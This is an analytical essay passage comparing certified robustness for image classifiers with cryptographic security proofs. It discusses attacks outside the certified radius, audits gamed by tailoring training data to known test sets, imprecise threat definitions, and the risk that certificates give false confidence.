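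Some researchers have tried to defend classifiers with proofs like those in cryptography. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) proves that attacking a full system is at least as hard as attacking a simpler, randomized classifier without query access. The paper assumes that the simpler attack is hard and leaves that assumption to be tested by experiment. Its proof is closer to a cryptographic reduction than a certificate is, but it relies on an unproven hardness assumption, a weakness that certificates avoid.

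The second difference is that a robustness certificate covers only one input and one radius, whereas a proof of chosen-ciphertext security covers every message encrypted with the scheme. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifiers give correct, certified answers for about two thirds of pictures at an L2 radius of 1. For the others, an attacker might succeed with a change of that size or less, or the classifier may already be wrong. An encryption scheme that protected only two thirds of messages would not be considered secure. This limited coverage is another reason not to rely on certificates alone, but it has no counterpart in the history of side channels.

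A percentage measured on test data can also mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studied audits in which a company proves a property of its model, such as accuracy, without revealing the model. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which prevents it from swapping the model later. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the committed model passes the test and reveals nothing else about it.

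Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knows the audit data in advance can construct training data to suit it. Their model scored over 99% on the audit data and less than 30% on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but its proof covered only the audit data. They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The remedy is to test on data independent of both the model and its training data.

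They did not test robustness certificates. A certificate issued for a new input doesn't depend on the test data, so this attack would not invalidate it. But certified accuracy is an average over test data, and a dishonest supplier who knew that data might be able to inflate it in a similar way.

### Acting outside the radius

A side-channel attacker observes something that the security model left out, such as a running time. An attacker on a certified classifier only needs to submit a picture, through the ordinary input, that has been changed by more than the certified radius. This is easier than a side-channel attack, which often requires precise timing, many repetitions or access to the device.

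Some other attacks on cryptography resemble attacks on certified models more closely than timing attacks do. In the usual definitions of secure encryption with a shared key, the attacker submits whole messages and gets back whole ciphertexts. Joux, Martinet and Valette noticed that a smart card may accept a message one block at a time and return each encrypted block immediately. The attacker can then choose each block after seeing the previous one encrypted, and CBC encryption is not secure against this. This attacker uses the normal input in a way that the definition didn't allow for, as does someone who submits a heavily altered picture to a certified model.

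A larger change to a picture is also harder to prevent than a timing leak. Programmers can often remove a timing leak without altering the encryption scheme, but the operator of a classifier can't reject pictures that are too far from the original, because she has no original to compare them with.

Ease of access strengthens the precedent, but it is weakened because an attacker usually gains less from fooling a classifier than from a side-channel attack. Brumley and Boneh's timing attack on OpenSSL recovered the private key, which would have let the attacker impersonate the server from then on. A misclassified picture gives the attacker one wrong answer, and she has to start again with the next picture. Even a perturbation outside the certified radius doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because the classifier may still be right.

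The two fields also differ in how much these attacks surprised researchers. According to Koblitz and Menezes, side channels have mattered in practice since at least the 1940s, but theorists made no serious attempt to model them until the 2000s. Critics of certified robustness raised the problem sooner. Cullen and colleagues cited two 2018 papers on rotations and other geometric changes that the usual norms are unlikely to cover. Those papers appeared around the same time as the first widely used certificates. Two papers are weak evidence of what the whole field knew, but they show that the limitation had been published by then.

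People who rely on certificates don't need the precedent of RSA to learn that attackers can leave the certified radius, because the Shadow Attack and the ghost certificates demonstrated it directly. But knowing this doesn't make them safer. The TLS standards mentioned the timing difference that Lucky Thirteen later exploited, but called it too small to matter. Gruss argued in *Every Threat Model is Wrong* that people often want to ignore a problem, so threat models don't simply reflect what people know.

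The cryptographic precedent is more useful for dangers that researchers did not see at first. Rounding errors and tampered random number generators arise from how the program runs, so they resemble the surprises in cryptography more closely than large changes to a picture do. Cryptography's record suggests that more problems of this kind will appear.

### Defining what should stay secret and what should stay the same

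In cryptography, a security model "precisely states what security should mean", as *Technical Perspective* puts it. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of when two pictures look the same to a person, so researchers use a norm as a substitute.

Exact definitions can also be wrong. Lipton recalled that at a 1976 workshop, a visitor leading a project to prove an operating system secure wrote down a formula meant to express that the system leaked no data. Lipton proved that the formula was true of every function, so satisfying it was no evidence that the system kept data secret. He also found that a protocol for playing poker at a distance revealed at least one bit of information about the cards, which was enough to cheat. That discovery influenced Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in developing the modern definition of secrecy.

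In both cases, someone could show mathematically what was wrong with the definition, and others could improve it. A norm is just as exact, and researchers can show that it puts a shifted copy of a picture further from the original than a picture of something else. But there is no precise statement of what people see, so they can't derive a better measure from one.

The lack of an exact definition strengthens the case against relying on a certified radius, and it also means that the cryptographers' remedy may not carry over. When cryptographers discover a leak, they can add it to the threat model and keep the same goal of secrecy. The new proof may be difficult and the protected program slow, but the decrypted message is still correct. Enlarging a certified radius, however, can make a classifier's answers wrong, as the altered MNIST digits showed.

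The problem is smaller where engineers can describe the relevant changes exactly, such as a camera tilting by up to five degrees or a patch covering at most two columns of pixels. If nothing else can change, a certificate for those changes covers what the user cares about. Designers can then add further kinds of change to the threat model, much as cryptographers add leaks to theirs.

### False confidence and partial guarantees

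Cullen and colleagues argued that certificates may make systems less secure. The word "certified" suggests complete protection, so people may see no need for other security measures. They warned that certificates might provide "more security theater than actual security", reassuring people more than protecting them.

Cullen and colleagues didn't measure how people who deploy classifiers understand certificates. Their case rests on how researchers present certificates and on a similar worry about differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can become little more than advertising. In *Mind the Gap*, the cryptographers Cohn-Gordon and Cremers (2017) found significant gaps between what users might expect from secure messaging apps and what researchers had proved about them, and urged researchers to state the limits of their analyses more openly. This evidence makes false confidence plausible,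 but it doesn't show how common it is among users of certificates. There may be few such users so far, because, according to Cullen and colleagues, research on certification has remained far from practical use.

Cullen and colleagues also appealed to cryptography, but as a model rather than a history of failure. They observed that developers of cryptographic software often settle on assumptions that let them build reliable systems and test them, instead of implementing the newest research directly. They recommended following the example of OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project that checks both its code and its proofs. Attention to practical use had also led differential privacy researchers to new questions about rounding errors and side channels. On this reading, cryptographers are worth imitating because they learned to examine the whole system around a proof.

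A partial guarantee can leave an operator more or less secure, depending on what she does with her other defences. Cullen and colleagues accepted that any improvement in robustness adds some security, but thought a false impression of security could outweigh it. Suppose, for illustration, that human review and other checks stop 50% of attacks, and a certified classifier would stop 30%. If the two work independently and she uses both, 35% of attacks succeed. If she trusts the certificate and drops the other checks, 70% succeed, compared with 50% before she had a certificate.

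Another reply is that certificates are for specialists, who understand the certificates' limits. Cullen and colleagues answered that other people in a company may rely on a certificate without understanding the details. They proposed describing certificates as limited assurances tied to particular threat models, sizes of change and kinds of data, which would reduce the danger while keeping the mathematics.

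The case for a partial guarantee is strongest where errors are accidental, such as those caused by dust or electronic noise, because nobody chooses them to get around the certificate. Gruss noted that a model more pessimistic than reality is good enough only "as long as there is no adversary". An adversary can use an attack that the model doesn't cover.

A small certified radius covers only mild accidents. If random noise changes each value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by about half a brightness step out of 255, the L2 size of the change is about 0.8, which is inside a radius of 1.16. At two brightness steps it is about 3, well outside. The classifier may still handle that noise well, because random changes rarely point in the worst direction, and engineers can test this by trying many samples. Certificates are more useful when a failure would be too rare for tests to find, or when the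 possible accidents form a known range. Airbus and ONERA researchers are working on a problem of this kind by certifying runway detectors against rotations.

Errors that at first happen only by accident can later be caused deliberately. Gruss's example was bugs in ordinary programs, which were mainly a reliability problem until the internet let attackers reach them. A classifier that receives pictures only from its own camera may face only accidental errors for years, although someone could still put a sticker in front of the lens. A filter that reads files from strangers has adversaries from the start.
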